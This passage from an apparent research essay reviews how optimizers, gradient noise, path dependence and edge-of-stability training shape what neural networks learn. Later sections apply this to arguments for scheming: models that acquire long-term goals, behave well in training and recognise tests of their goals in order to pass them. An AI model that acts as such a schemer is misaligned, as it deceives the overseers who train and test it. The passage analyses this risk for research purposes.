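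Muon removes the factors that make the rates differ. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analysed spectral descent, a simplified Muon that equalizes the singular values exactly and has no memory of past gradients. Under this rule, with the full-batch gradient, u and v both rise at a constant speed until their product reaches λ. Since u = √θ,

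dθ/dt = √θ until θ = λ

The growth rate no longer depends on λ, so all features grow together. The weakest reaches its final size first because that size is the smallest.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, add a third case, in which gradient noise is large compared with the gradient. The average path of spectral descent is then

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

The table applies the three equations to two features, of strengths 4 and 1, that both start at θ = 0.001.

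| Rule | Strength 4 half learned at | Strength 1 half learned at | Progress of the weaker feature when the stronger is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.07 | 6.91 | 0.8% |
| Full-batch Muon | 2.77 | 1.35 | 100% |
| Noise-smoothed Muon | 0.87 | 1.70 | 19% |

Only the order of learning can be compared between rows, not the times, because each equation has its own unit of time. Gradient flow learns the stronger feature first, full-batch Muon finishes learning the weaker one first, and adding noise restores gradient flow's order.

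It restores the order only partly, as the last column shows. Under gradient flow, the network has hardly begun learning the weaker feature when it has half learned the stronger one, whereas under noise-smoothed Muon it learns the two with a good deal of overlap. If both features start a thousand times smaller, the gap between their half-learned times under gradient flow roughly doubles, from 4.8 to 10.0, while the times for both kinds of Muon barely change.

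### How noise restores the order

In this simple network, Muon keeps only the sign of each feature's gradient and takes a step of fixed size. If one feature has a gradient of 0.4 and another has a gradient of 0.1, both get a full step when there is no noise. When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the larger gradient comes out positive about 66% of the time, so its steps average 0.31 of a full step. The smaller one comes out positive about 54% of the time, so its steps average 0.08. These averages differ by a factor of nearly four, as the gradients do, so the noise makes the average update depend on gradient size again.

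Jacobs and Burkholz's equation assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction and shrinks as the loss falls. When they ran Muon with one example per batch on a real matrix problem with five features and 2,000 examples, it learned the features one after another, with longer delays between them than the equation predicts. They suggest that real gradient noise, which is concentrated in a few directions, may explain the difference. Adding layers also makes the order more distinct. For a network with L layers, the factor √θ becomes θ^(1−1/L), which approaches the factor θ of two-layer gradient flow as L grows.

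So the update rule alone does not determine whether learning is sequential, because Muon learns sequentially at some batch sizes and not at others.

### Order and destination

Optimizers can learn things in a different order and still reach the same result. In Vasudeva and colleagues' linear model, gradient descent and spectral descent end at the same solution. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, likewise found that from very small starting weights, gradient descent and Muon both reach solutions in which the two layers contribute equally. They also found that Muon's fixed-size steps cannot diverge in this problem, even above the sharpness limit for gradient descent, though this may not hold for language models. At a constant learning rate, Muon keeps jumping around the solution, so it converges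 only if the learning rate falls.

The order still matters if training stops early. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 99% of the training images. The strongest components of these images corresponded to colour, and weaker ones to the shapes of the digits. Muon did better than two comparable rules on images with the opposite colour, especially early in training. They also trained on photographs where some classes had 20 times as many examples as others. The rules had similar accuracy on the common classes, but Muon was more accurate on the rare ones, again mostly early in training.

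Where many solutions fit the data perfectly, the update rule and gradient noise can also affect which one training reaches. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a network on 40 examples, each with 100 inputs, of which only five mattered. Each input's coefficient was the product of 20 weights. In this network, Muon reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and is also a common simplification of Adam. Sign descent reached a low loss with the full batch but used many irrelevant inputs. It recovered the five relevant inputs when trained on one example per batch, or when artificial noise was added to the full-batch gradient.

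With only two weights per coefficient, noise made the solution simpler but did not recover the exact rule. According to the theory, this is because noisy sign descent from very small starting weights favours the solution with the smallest sum of |θ|^(1+1/L), where L is the number of weights in each product. Gradient flow favours the smallest sum of |θ|. For example, if one solution uses a single input with a coefficient of 1 and another uses two inputs with coefficients of 0.6, the sums of |θ| are 1 and 1.2, so gradient flow favours the single input. With L = 2, the sums for noisy sign descent are 1 and about 0.93, so it favours the two inputs.

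| Rule | Cost of using one input | Cost of using two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1 | 1.20 |
| Noisy sign descent, L = 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Noisy sign descent, L = 20 | 1 | 1.17 |

In the shallow network, noisy sign descent learns strong features sooner but is biased towards the less sparse of these two solutions. Sequential learning and a bias towards sparse solutions often occur together, but they are different properties.

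For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which counts the directions a weight matrix uses but discounts the weak ones. A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, and one with singular values of 4 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.65. They used Muon to train a small vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Smaller batches gave lower effective ranks at every learning rate they tried. The combined effective rank of the matrices that control what the network attends to also rose, by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest.

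In a language model with 162 million parameters, the total effective rank rose by 0.6% when the batch size quadrupled, or by 0.3% when the learning rate rose too. This trend was very small but consistent across three runs. Every model saw the same amount of text, so larger batches also meant fewer updates, and a network that has moved less from its random starting weights may have a higher rank for that reason alone. The vision result is therefore much better evidence that batch size affects simplicity under Muon. Both results concern rank, which is only one meaning of "simple".

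### Adam and the bent boundary

The clearest result for Adam comes from a task with two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster, so it also depends on the vertical coordinate.

*The Rich and the Simple* proves that gradient flow turns every neuron to face directly left or right, which gives a straight boundary that ignores the vertical coordinate. Adam without its memory of past gradients, which is sign descent, turns some neurons diagonally, and this gives a bent boundary closer to the best one. The difference again comes from the size of the gradient. A neuron that points slightly upwards has a smaller gradient vertically than horizontally. Gradient flow follows the larger gradient,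 whereas sign descent moves equally far in both directions.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer. In experiments with ordinary data and the full version of Adam, the boundaries had the same shapes. The accuracy gain on new points from the same clusters was small, about 0.3 percentage points in the main comparison.

The difference was larger when a correlation in the training data did not hold in the test data. The researchers trained networks to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, using images with a small corner patch whose colour also indicated the answer. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, the network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and the one trained with Adam got 86%. A linear model gave the same answer as the SGD network on 95.5% of the test images and the same answer as the Adam network on 84%, so Adam had also learned the less linear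 rule.

In another task, each image joined a picture of a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. On the group of images where each network did worst, the network trained with SGD had 0.8% accuracy and the one trained with Adam had 14.2%, so both mostly followed the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these accuracies to 71% and 85%, which means both networks had already learned a good deal about the photographs without using it. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on four standard tests with misleading cues, two with images and two with text.

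These results limit an older generalization. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reported that when several features predicted the label perfectly, networks relied only on the simplest, across a range of architectures, datasets and optimizers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related effect for two-layer networks trained with SGD. In its setup, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, but a simpler cue also predicts it. If the cue correlates with the label as strongly as possible, it eventually suppresses the true rule.

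From this evidence, one might conclude that SGD takes shortcuts and that Adam and Muon avoid them. That would be a mistake.

### A brighter or fainter pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues added a different shortcut to handwritten digits. Every training image had one extra pixel lit up, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could get the label from either the handwriting or the pixel. To see which it used, they tested it on digits without the extra pixel and on digits with the pixel in the wrong place.

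With the pixel at its standard brightness, SGD's best score on plain digits during training was higher than Muon's. On the conflicting images, the network trained with SGD ended up following the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Adam also did worse than SGD. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by sequential learning. When the pixel is faint, handwriting is the stronger feature, so SGD learns it first and for a while relies on little else, while Muon learns both features together. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns the pixel first, and learning both together becomes an advantage for Muon. This explanation also fits Vasudeva and colleagues' coloured digits, where colour was the dominant feature and Muon did better.

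The explanation fits the curves well, but the researchers had to infer each feature's strength from the network's behavior because they had no independent way to measure it inside a non-linear network. They checked that both features were present in the last hidden layer throughout training, so the optimizers differed in how much weight the network gave each feature rather than in whether it had learned them. Muon also differed from SGD with ordinary batches of 64 images, so whatever sequential learning the noise restored did not make the two rules equivalent.

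The faint pixel also separates two meanings of "simple". A rule that reads the label from the position of one pixel should take far fewer bits to write down than a rule for recognizing handwriting, but SGD favoured handwriting because it was the stronger feature in the data. If description length is the meaning that matters, SGD had the weaker simplicity bias here.

### Shared rules and separate ones

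In a second experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether a network finds one rule or memorizes many. They built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Each kind of input had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task was always the same, to turn each number into a particular list of values. Each kind of input and output had its own layer, but all the data passed through one shared middle layer.

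The network trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. With SGD, it learned to produce correct answers for all 49. With spectral descent, it reached an equally low training loss but did badly on the other 35. The shared layer had a rank of about four after SGD, which is as many directions as the task needs, and a much higher effective rank after spectral descent.

Under gradient descent, a pathway that serves many combinations receives gradients from all of them, so it grows faster than one that serves a single combination. Gradient descent therefore learns the shared rule. Spectral descent equalizes the growth rates, which removes the shared rule's advantage. Each batch contained one example from every training combination, a quarter of the 56 possible examples, so it was less noisy than a random batch. Jacobs and Burkholz did not use this task, so whether noisier batches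 would help spectral descent find the shared rule remains open.

The researchers looked for the same effect in small transformers. Each learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and then had to count in steps of −2. The transformer trained with SGD counted in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not.

This result is fragile. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy loss, when they normalized the activations between layers, and when they added non-linear layers between the attention layers. Language models normally use all three. Changing the order of the training data didn't help Muon, although forcing AdamW to train parts of the network one after another improved AdamW's performance at some learning rates. The experiment shows that an optimizer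 can affect whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it is poor evidence that Muon makes large language models memorize more.

### The same shortcut in another form

Knowing a shortcut's strength and the optimizer is not enough to predict the outcome. Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, compared two versions of one cue, again on the task of telling the digit 0 from 1 and 2. One version occupied four extra inputs, like a bright patch, and the other was a faint tint spread over 196 inputs. Both had the same total squared size and matched the label in 95% of the training images. Ortega then reversed the cue at test time and compared the networks at equal training loss.

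| Accuracy with the cue reversed | 4 inputs | 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with an L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and this sum does not depend on how the cue is spread across the inputs. AdamW instead shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, separately from the gradient. In idealized conditions, this keeps each weight between −B and B. A neuron's response to a patch with a size of ½ on each of four inputs is then at most 4 × ½ × B = 2B. For a tint with a size of 1/14 on each of 196 inputs, the maximum is 14B. AdamW therefore limits the response to the patch much more than the response to the tint.

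To check this explanation, Ortega trained networks with plain SGD but confined the weights to such a range, and accuracy again fell, from 76.4% for the patch to 20.8% for the tint. The explanation is incomplete, because AdamW kept some advantage over SGD when Ortega mixed the inputs of the digit and the cue, while SGD with confined weights did not. The effect also shrank when the cue was much stronger or less reliable. Adam with an L2 penalty, however, showed no clear difference from SGD in either version of the task. *The Rich and the Simple* used a similar task, so Adam's advantage on coloured patches in that paper may depend on the regularization as well as on the update rule.

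*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports another condition that can remove an optimizer's advantage. The task had three kinds of example, each with its own rule, and the rarest kind made up 10% of the data. Training with Muon gave 67.6% accuracy on the rarest kind, compared with 55.6% for SGD with momentum and 56.0% for Adam. This looks like the even-handed learning the theory predicts.

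But most of the task's 3,124 inputs were irrelevant. When the researchers kept these inputs but froze the weights attached to the background noise among them, accuracy on the rare examples rose to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam. Muon no longer led, although the rare rule was as rare as before. Much of the original difference must have come from how the three optimizers handled irrelevant inputs.

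The ranking also changed with the task. Zhang and Liu tested tasks in which the label was the product of several hidden signs, so knowing all but one of them gave no information about the label. With ten signs, SGD reached 84.8% accuracy, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%. All three did well with eight or fewer signs and were close to guessing with thirteen or more.

Whether training prefers the simpler feature therefore depends on the combination of optimizer, batch size and dataset, and in Ortega's case also on the form of weight decay. This is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and Adam usually reach the same functions in proportion to their volume. Their study compared labels on test images that resembled the training images, and on such data the optimizers in most of the experiments above also perform about equally well. The large differences appear when a correlation from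 training breaks or features appear in a new combination. Those are also the situations that matter for scheming, because a schemer behaves well on everything that resembles its training.

### From features to goals

If the equal growth of features under Muon carried over to goals, it might weaken any preference for goals with short descriptions, and therefore Hubinger's simplicity argument. But Belrose and Pope's case against scheming also relies on biases that researchers have observed in ordinary networks, including a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. A change of optimizer could weaken those biases too, so the direction of the overall effect is unclear.

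Mallen and Shlegeris contrast one general motive, such as wanting reward, with a kludge of separate motives that each work in some situations. If motives grew as pathways do in the linear network with seven inputs and outputs, SGD would favour a general motive, because every training environment would strengthen it. Muon would give the separate motives a better chance. Since reward-seekers and schemers both have general motives, Muon might then produce fewer of each and more kludges.

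That is only an analogy, and it may not hold. In the linear theory, a feature's strength is a statistic of the training data that a researcher can calculate before training. Nobody knows of a corresponding number for a goal such as gaining power after deployment. A goal also affects behaviour through planning, and a schemer can follow any cue that training rewards without caring about the cue itself. None of the networks in these experiments plans, and none was trained with reinforcement learning, where the model's actions determine which data it sees.

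The test method is also hard to apply to a schemer. Researchers could tell which feature a network used by showing it images in which the pixel and the handwriting indicated different labels, but a schemer that recognized a similar test of its goals could pass it.

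## The view that the path of training decides

A feature that a network learns early reduces the error that would have driven it to learn a later one. If goals work the same way, the outcome of training depends on the order in which a model acquires its goals and abilities, and cannot be predicted from any fixed preference for simple solutions. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process.

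An invented example with two weights, u and v, shows how starting weights can affect which feature a network relies on. Features A and B both predict a target of 1, but B is twice as strong, so the network's output is u² + 2v². Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the ratio v²/u⁴ never changes. If u² starts at 0.01 and v² at 0.000001, the trained network fits the target perfectly and gets about 98% of its output from A. With the two starting values swapped, it fits equally well but gets almost all of its output from B.

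Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, here 0.0005 times u² + v². B needs smaller weights to produce the same output, so by time t the ratio v²/u⁴ has grown by a factor of e^(0.002t). If A has the head start, the network still fits the target with A by about time 3. But by time 2,300 half of its output comes from B, and eventually nearly all of it does. A developer would therefore find strong path dependence if training stopped at time 100, but almost none if it stopped at time 10,000.

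### Claims that can come apart

Hebbar and Hubinger divide path dependence into several claims, which they suspect are correlated but could hold separately. One concerns variance across runs, or how much the finished models differ when only the random seed changes. Another is that models fall into a few distinct, stable clusters, so that a model joins one early in training and further training returns it there after a small disturbance.

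They also ask whether later training preserves or replaces early circuits, which are parts of the network that each do a particular job. Finally, they ask whether the inductive bias has a closed form, which Hubinger's simplicity argument requires. If it has one, one can tell which of two finished models is more likely by inspecting them, for example by counting their components. Otherwise, one has to reason through training stage by stage.

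If early properties persist, developers can check a model's goals halfway through training, while it is still fairly weak, and expect the result to hold later. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures might then get very different models. A commenter on the post suggests asking about particular training processes instead of machine learning in general, since some are probably much more path dependent than others.

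### The race between goals and understanding

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a separate argument for scheming under high path dependence, which does not rely on simplicity or speed. Early in training, a model acquires proxies, goals that usually coincide with the intended one, such as moving right when the intended goal is to reach the coin. Training then improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world.

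Improving a proxy goal brings diminishing returns. Xu (2020) points out in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* that once the proxy agrees with the intended goal in 99% of cases, the benefit of correcting it further is 99% smaller. But the model keeps gaining from better knowledge of the world, which eventually includes how training works, so it will probably understand training before its goal is right.

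At that point, the model knows more about what the developers want than its goal reflects. Hubinger considers two changes that would use this knowledge. Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. But the pointer may pick out the wrong thing, as when a duckling follows the first creature it sees, and each error lowers performance until training corrects it. Training could instead remove the time limit from a proxy, so that a model that wanted gold coins in this episode now wants them indefinitely. This model is a schemer and performs as well as its knowledge allows. Its goal no longer affects its score, so the gradient stops correcting the goal.

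The argument is weaker for simple objectives. Hubinger thinks a model trained only to predict text might learn that goal correctly before it could scheme. Developers could also keep training against a proxy goal by continually adding examples where it fails. Xu replies that training on such examples equally rewards a better understanding of what the developers want, which a schemer can also use.

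Hubinger offers this as an argument about high path dependence, and it does need early goals to survive. But it does not predict much variance across runs, since most runs should take the same route to scheming. Finding that models differ between seeds therefore supports it less than one might expect.

### The nearest goal

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a schemer could arise. A model might happen to acquire an ambitious long-term goal and start scheming once it understands its situation. Or training might create such a goal because scheming earns more reward. Carlsmith calls the second the "nearest max-reward goal" story. In it, a model already understands its situation but has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. Training then moves it to the nearest goal that earns the maximum, which may be a schemer's goal. "Nearest" refers to the change training would actually make, roughly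 the one that increases reward most steeply.

The main reason to expect a schemer is that so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them is probably close by. Carlsmith returns to Bob's restaurants, this time with ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of his house. If each is equally likely to be at any distance up to ten miles, there is a 91% chance that the nearest is Chinese. But Carlsmith notes that the distances might be correlated. If all the Chinese restaurants are across a river that adds two miles to each journey, the nearest restaurant is Mexican about 90% of the time. Schemers' goals could similarly all be farther away, because a model that cares only about the current episode would have to start caring about what happens afterwards.

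Earlier training also tends to leave a model close to the intended goal. A model that pursues round gold things needs only a small correction to pursue gold coins. If a model's motives are a tangle of habits directed at the current episode, redirecting all of them towards a distant future may be much harder than changing a single goal.

Carlsmith's other objection is that gradient descent cannot jump straight to a better goal. Each small change has to increase reward, and it is unclear that caring about coins over a slightly longer period would do so. Carlsmith considers the objection fairly strong but not decisive, because a space with so many dimensions may contain a gradual route. Asked how a pointer could replace proxies gradually, Hubinger answered that a new circuit could grow beside the old ones and slowly take over as it proved more accurate. It is less clear whether the time limit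 on a goal could disappear in the same way.

### When steps are large

Xu states the assumption about step size explicitly, writing that each step makes the model "maximally infinitesimally better" at the training objective. This describes gradient flow, under which "nearest" and "incremental" have fairly clear meanings because the path is continuous, always follows the direction of steepest descent, and never increases the loss.

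At the edge of stability, the direction of a single step is weak evidence of where training is heading. One could instead measure which goal is "nearest" along the average path, but the limit on sharpness may then change which goal that is.

Large steps can also carry training over a narrow rise in the loss. This weakens the objection about small changes if a half-formed schemer would earn slightly less reward than before. Large steps don't help if the reward would be exactly the same, because the gradient is then zero and gives no step at any learning rate.

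The update rule also affects how near each goal is. Suppose training can reach one goal by changing a single parameter by 2, and another by changing nine parameters by 1 each. The first goal is nearer in Euclidean distance (2 against 3). But Adam without its running averages of past gradients moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, so it can reach the second goal in half as many steps. Nobody knows whether turning a model into a schemer would involve a few large changes or many small ones.

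Step size also affects how much the order of the data matters. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate the question of which solution a Bayesian learner would favour from the question of when an optimizer moves between solutions. The order of the data has no bearing on the Bayesian preference, but it can change the optimizer's path. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the size of the effect for one small SGD step on each of two data sources, A and B:

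θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here θ_AB is the result of training on A and then B, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of each source's loss at the start. The difference arises because a step on one source changes the other source's gradient. Halving the step size η cuts the difference to a quarter. Since a run then needs twice as many steps, the total effect of swapping neighbouring batches should roughly halve, and it vanishes under gradient flow. The order of long stages can still matter under gradient flow, because each stage moves the parameters a long way. With AdamW, the difference is proportional to η instead of η², so it shrinks more slowly.

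In four language models, Sweeney could use the weights to match two models to their training orders in 92% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. The trace of the order faded with further training.

### Runs that differ only slightly

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which two copies of an image classifier were trained on the same data in the same order, after a change to as little as one weight in one copy. When the change was made at the very start, the copies reliably ended in different basins, with a rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training led to a much smaller rise. Halfway through, only very large changes had this effect. This resembles the stable clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger describe, in which the cluster a run ends in is settled early.

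A slower initial increase in the learning rate, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all reduced this sensitivity, while Adam and weight decay increased it. No combination tested removed it at the start of training. Mingard and colleagues used very wide networks, so their results may understate path dependence. But networks in different basins can behave alike, and the copies reached similar accuracy.

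Differences in behaviour are easier to find on data unlike the training data. Hubinger cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times on the same data. The resulting models performed about equally well on familiar examples, but some generalized completely differently.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in small language models that learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, or a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. All the training questions fitted both rules, though most of the other training sentences favoured the correct one.

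The experiment used 80 models per setting, differing only in their seed, which were tested on sentences where the two rules disagree. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they had learned the wrong rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. The larger models were therefore more consistent individually, but their results varied more from seed to seed.

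Size had the opposite effect in another of their experiments. They replaced the last layers of pretrained models with random weights and trained the models further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that had learned the answer format and a group that had not, though the split was not visible in the training loss. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

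*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) has results closer to the question of goals. It reports whether fine-tuning on insecure code made various language models more misaligned in general, using two seeds per model. Two models showed the effect clearly in both runs, and three in only one. This count overstates the inconsistency, because all three had effects in the same direction in both runs, and one of the unclear runs only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

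### Late replacement

Grokking is the standard example on the other side. A network learning clock arithmetic, for instance, quickly fits its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time, then fairly suddenly starts getting the new ones right. Hubinger treats this as evidence of low path dependence, because the network arrives at the exact rule whatever it was doing before.

Cullen and colleagues explain grokking as a move from a basin of solutions that memorize to a basin of solutions that generalize, which a Bayesian learner would favour because its learning coefficient λ is lower. They trained small networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 different seeds and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, long after training accuracy had stopped changing.

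Cullen and colleagues' measurements support this explanation better than their formulas do. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the formulas give λ at most pK/2 for memorizing and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing solution, which is larger. The two values are not directly comparable, because the formula for memorizing treats the first layer as frozen. They also note that trained networks may fall below the typical value.

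Even if the explanation is right, a lower λ does not determine how soon the move happens. As in the example with two weights, an early solution can last until training stops. Late replacement does not necessarily favour safety either, because, as Hebbar and Hubinger point out, it could remove a good property that had seemed stable for most of training.

Networks that grok also converge mainly in the function they compute. The algorithm can still vary with the random seed, as in Levine's example of group multiplication.

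### Pretraining and later stages

The broad course of pretraining varies little. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints and found the same phases in three architectures. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale internal structure in four small models with different seeds. Reordering the data seems mainly to change the timing. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), models passed through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

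Individual predictions vary more. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size that differed in random seed became more alike while they learned how common each word is, moved apart as they began to use context, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, and the smallest hardly converged. On rare words, the finished models agreed less than they had before training.

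Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether there is a trade-off between predicting a finished model from its own earlier state and predicting it from another run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of predictability in 50 pretraining runs by comparing answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers at about 0.5, and so did the answers of finished models with different seeds. Later in training, each model's answers agreed more closely with its final ones, while agreement between seeds stayed about the same. The two kinds of predictability therefore need not trade off, and in Fehlauer and colleagues' larger models the runs grew more alike late in training. However, two of the 50 *PolyPythias* runs were clear outliers,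 so a handful of similar runs cannot rule out an occasional exception.

The effect of a training stage can depend on earlier training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained language model different data for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave them all the same instruction tuning. A copy that had finished pretraining on safety text and one that had finished on web text then refused harmful requests about equally often. After both copies went through the same preference training, the refusal rate had fallen by 24.0 percentage points in the safety-text copy and 32.2 in the web-text copy.

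The safety text had this effect only when it came last. This is path dependence, but recent data had more influence, whereas Hubinger's argument depends on early goals persisting. The effect was close to zero when the same 500 million tokens followed about four trillion others, so it may be small in pretraining runs of realistic length.

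## Whether large language models are trained at the edge of stability

Most of the evidence that a limit on sharpness shapes training comes from small image classifiers, often trained with the full-batch gradient. If large language models never come near the limit, the limit cannot rule out any solutions they might reach. It would then give no reason to doubt alignment arguments that assume very small steps, though gradient noise and the update rule still might.

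### Why small experiments might not carry over

A small image classifier usually passes over the same images many times, so its loss is a fixed function whose sharpness researchers can measure. A language model typically sees most of its pretraining text only once, and each batch is a tiny fraction of that text. OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training (checkpoints), was trained on about 4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, each one millionth of the total. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes that with such data the gradient noise never goes away, so the sharpness need not settle near 2/η.

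Adam changes the limit too. Because it rescales each parameter's gradient, researchers have to rescale the curvature in the same way, which gives the preconditioned sharpness. For AdamW, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ sets how long Adam's running average of gradients lasts. With η = 0.001, γ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the limit is about 38,000. Weight decay hardly affects it, but the averaging makes it 19 times as high as it would otherwise be.

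The main obstacle was the amount of computation required. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers can find its largest eigenvalue without writing it out, by computing its products with chosen vectors, but this may take hundreds of products. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate that each product takes about three times as much computation as a gradient. The fast attention code used for large models often cannot compute second derivatives. According to Kalra and colleagues, most earlier studies therefore used networks with only about 10 million parameters.

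Software such as *HessFormer* (2025) now spreads Hessian calculations over many processors, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for open models with up to 100 billion parameters. But a finished model's eigenvalues cannot show whether it was trained at the edge of stability, because the stability limit depends on the step size, the batch size and the optimizer's internal state during training.

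### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues found a way to avoid the Hessian. They find the learning rate, η_c, above which the optimizer's next update would increase the loss, and define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. They start from a trial learning rate, double or halve it until the resulting loss crosses the current loss, and then narrow down the crossing point. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

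For plain gradient descent in a bowl-shaped valley, critical sharpness is the average curvature across directions, weighted by the squared gradient in each. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the gradient components in those directions are 1 and 3, the critical sharpness is (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9, although the sharpness is 100. The two measures agree only when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature.

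The researchers first trained transformers with about 100 million parameters, using AdamW and about a million tokens per step. At this size they could also compute the preconditioned sharpness directly. At a constant learning rate, it climbed to the limit and then oscillated around it, while critical sharpness followed the same pattern at somewhat lower values. Under a common pretraining schedule, the sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and climbed again as the rate decayed.

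Kalra and colleagues then measured the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B at its released checkpoints. After an early fall, it rose throughout the rest of pretraining and throughout mid-training, a further stage on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but it does not show that the model was at the edge of stability. The learning rate was falling almost all the time, which raised the stability limit, so the sharpness could have risen with the limit or stayed far below it. They also used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones, which changes the limit, and had to reconstruct Adam's running averages.

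### A test with fixed curvature

Cai and colleagues tested directly whether training was at the edge of stability. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss on every batch with a quadratic approximation, which has constant curvature. They then simulated 25 or 50 steps of training at various multiples of the actual learning rate. Unlike the real loss, the approximation has no flatter regions for the parameters to move into, so they diverge if the learning rate is too high. Cai and colleagues counted a checkpoint as being at the edge if the lowest learning rate that caused divergence was between 0.9 and 1.1 times the actual rate. Because the simulated steps use random batches, the test also includes the effect of gradient noise.

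They applied it to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. One set of runs compared models with 104, 344 and 787 million parameters at eight peak learning rates. At the three lowest rates, each size had 30 checkpoints, of which 17 were at the edge for the smallest model, 18 for the middle one and 19 for the largest. Many of the others narrowly missed the cut-off. For 29 of the largest model's 30 checkpoints, the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverged was between 0.9 and 1.2 times the actual rate.

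Higher learning rates took training past the edge. At the highest peak rate, 0.04, the simulation was stable only up to about a tenth of the actual rate, on average, and the models ended with a higher loss. But being past the edge doesn't always mean the settings are bad. The best peak rate for the largest model was 0.0025, and at that rate and above, 44 of its 50 checkpoints were past the edge. So a developer who tunes the learning rate for the lowest loss may end up near the edge or past it.

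### Negative curvature

The approximation can also fail whatever the learning rate. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, its curvature λ there is negative, and the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 at any step size. With λ = −5, the distance grows by 50% per step when η = 0.1 and by 5% when η = 0.01, so smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. Cai and colleagues had to add a penalty to cancel the negative curvature before they could test for the edge of stability.

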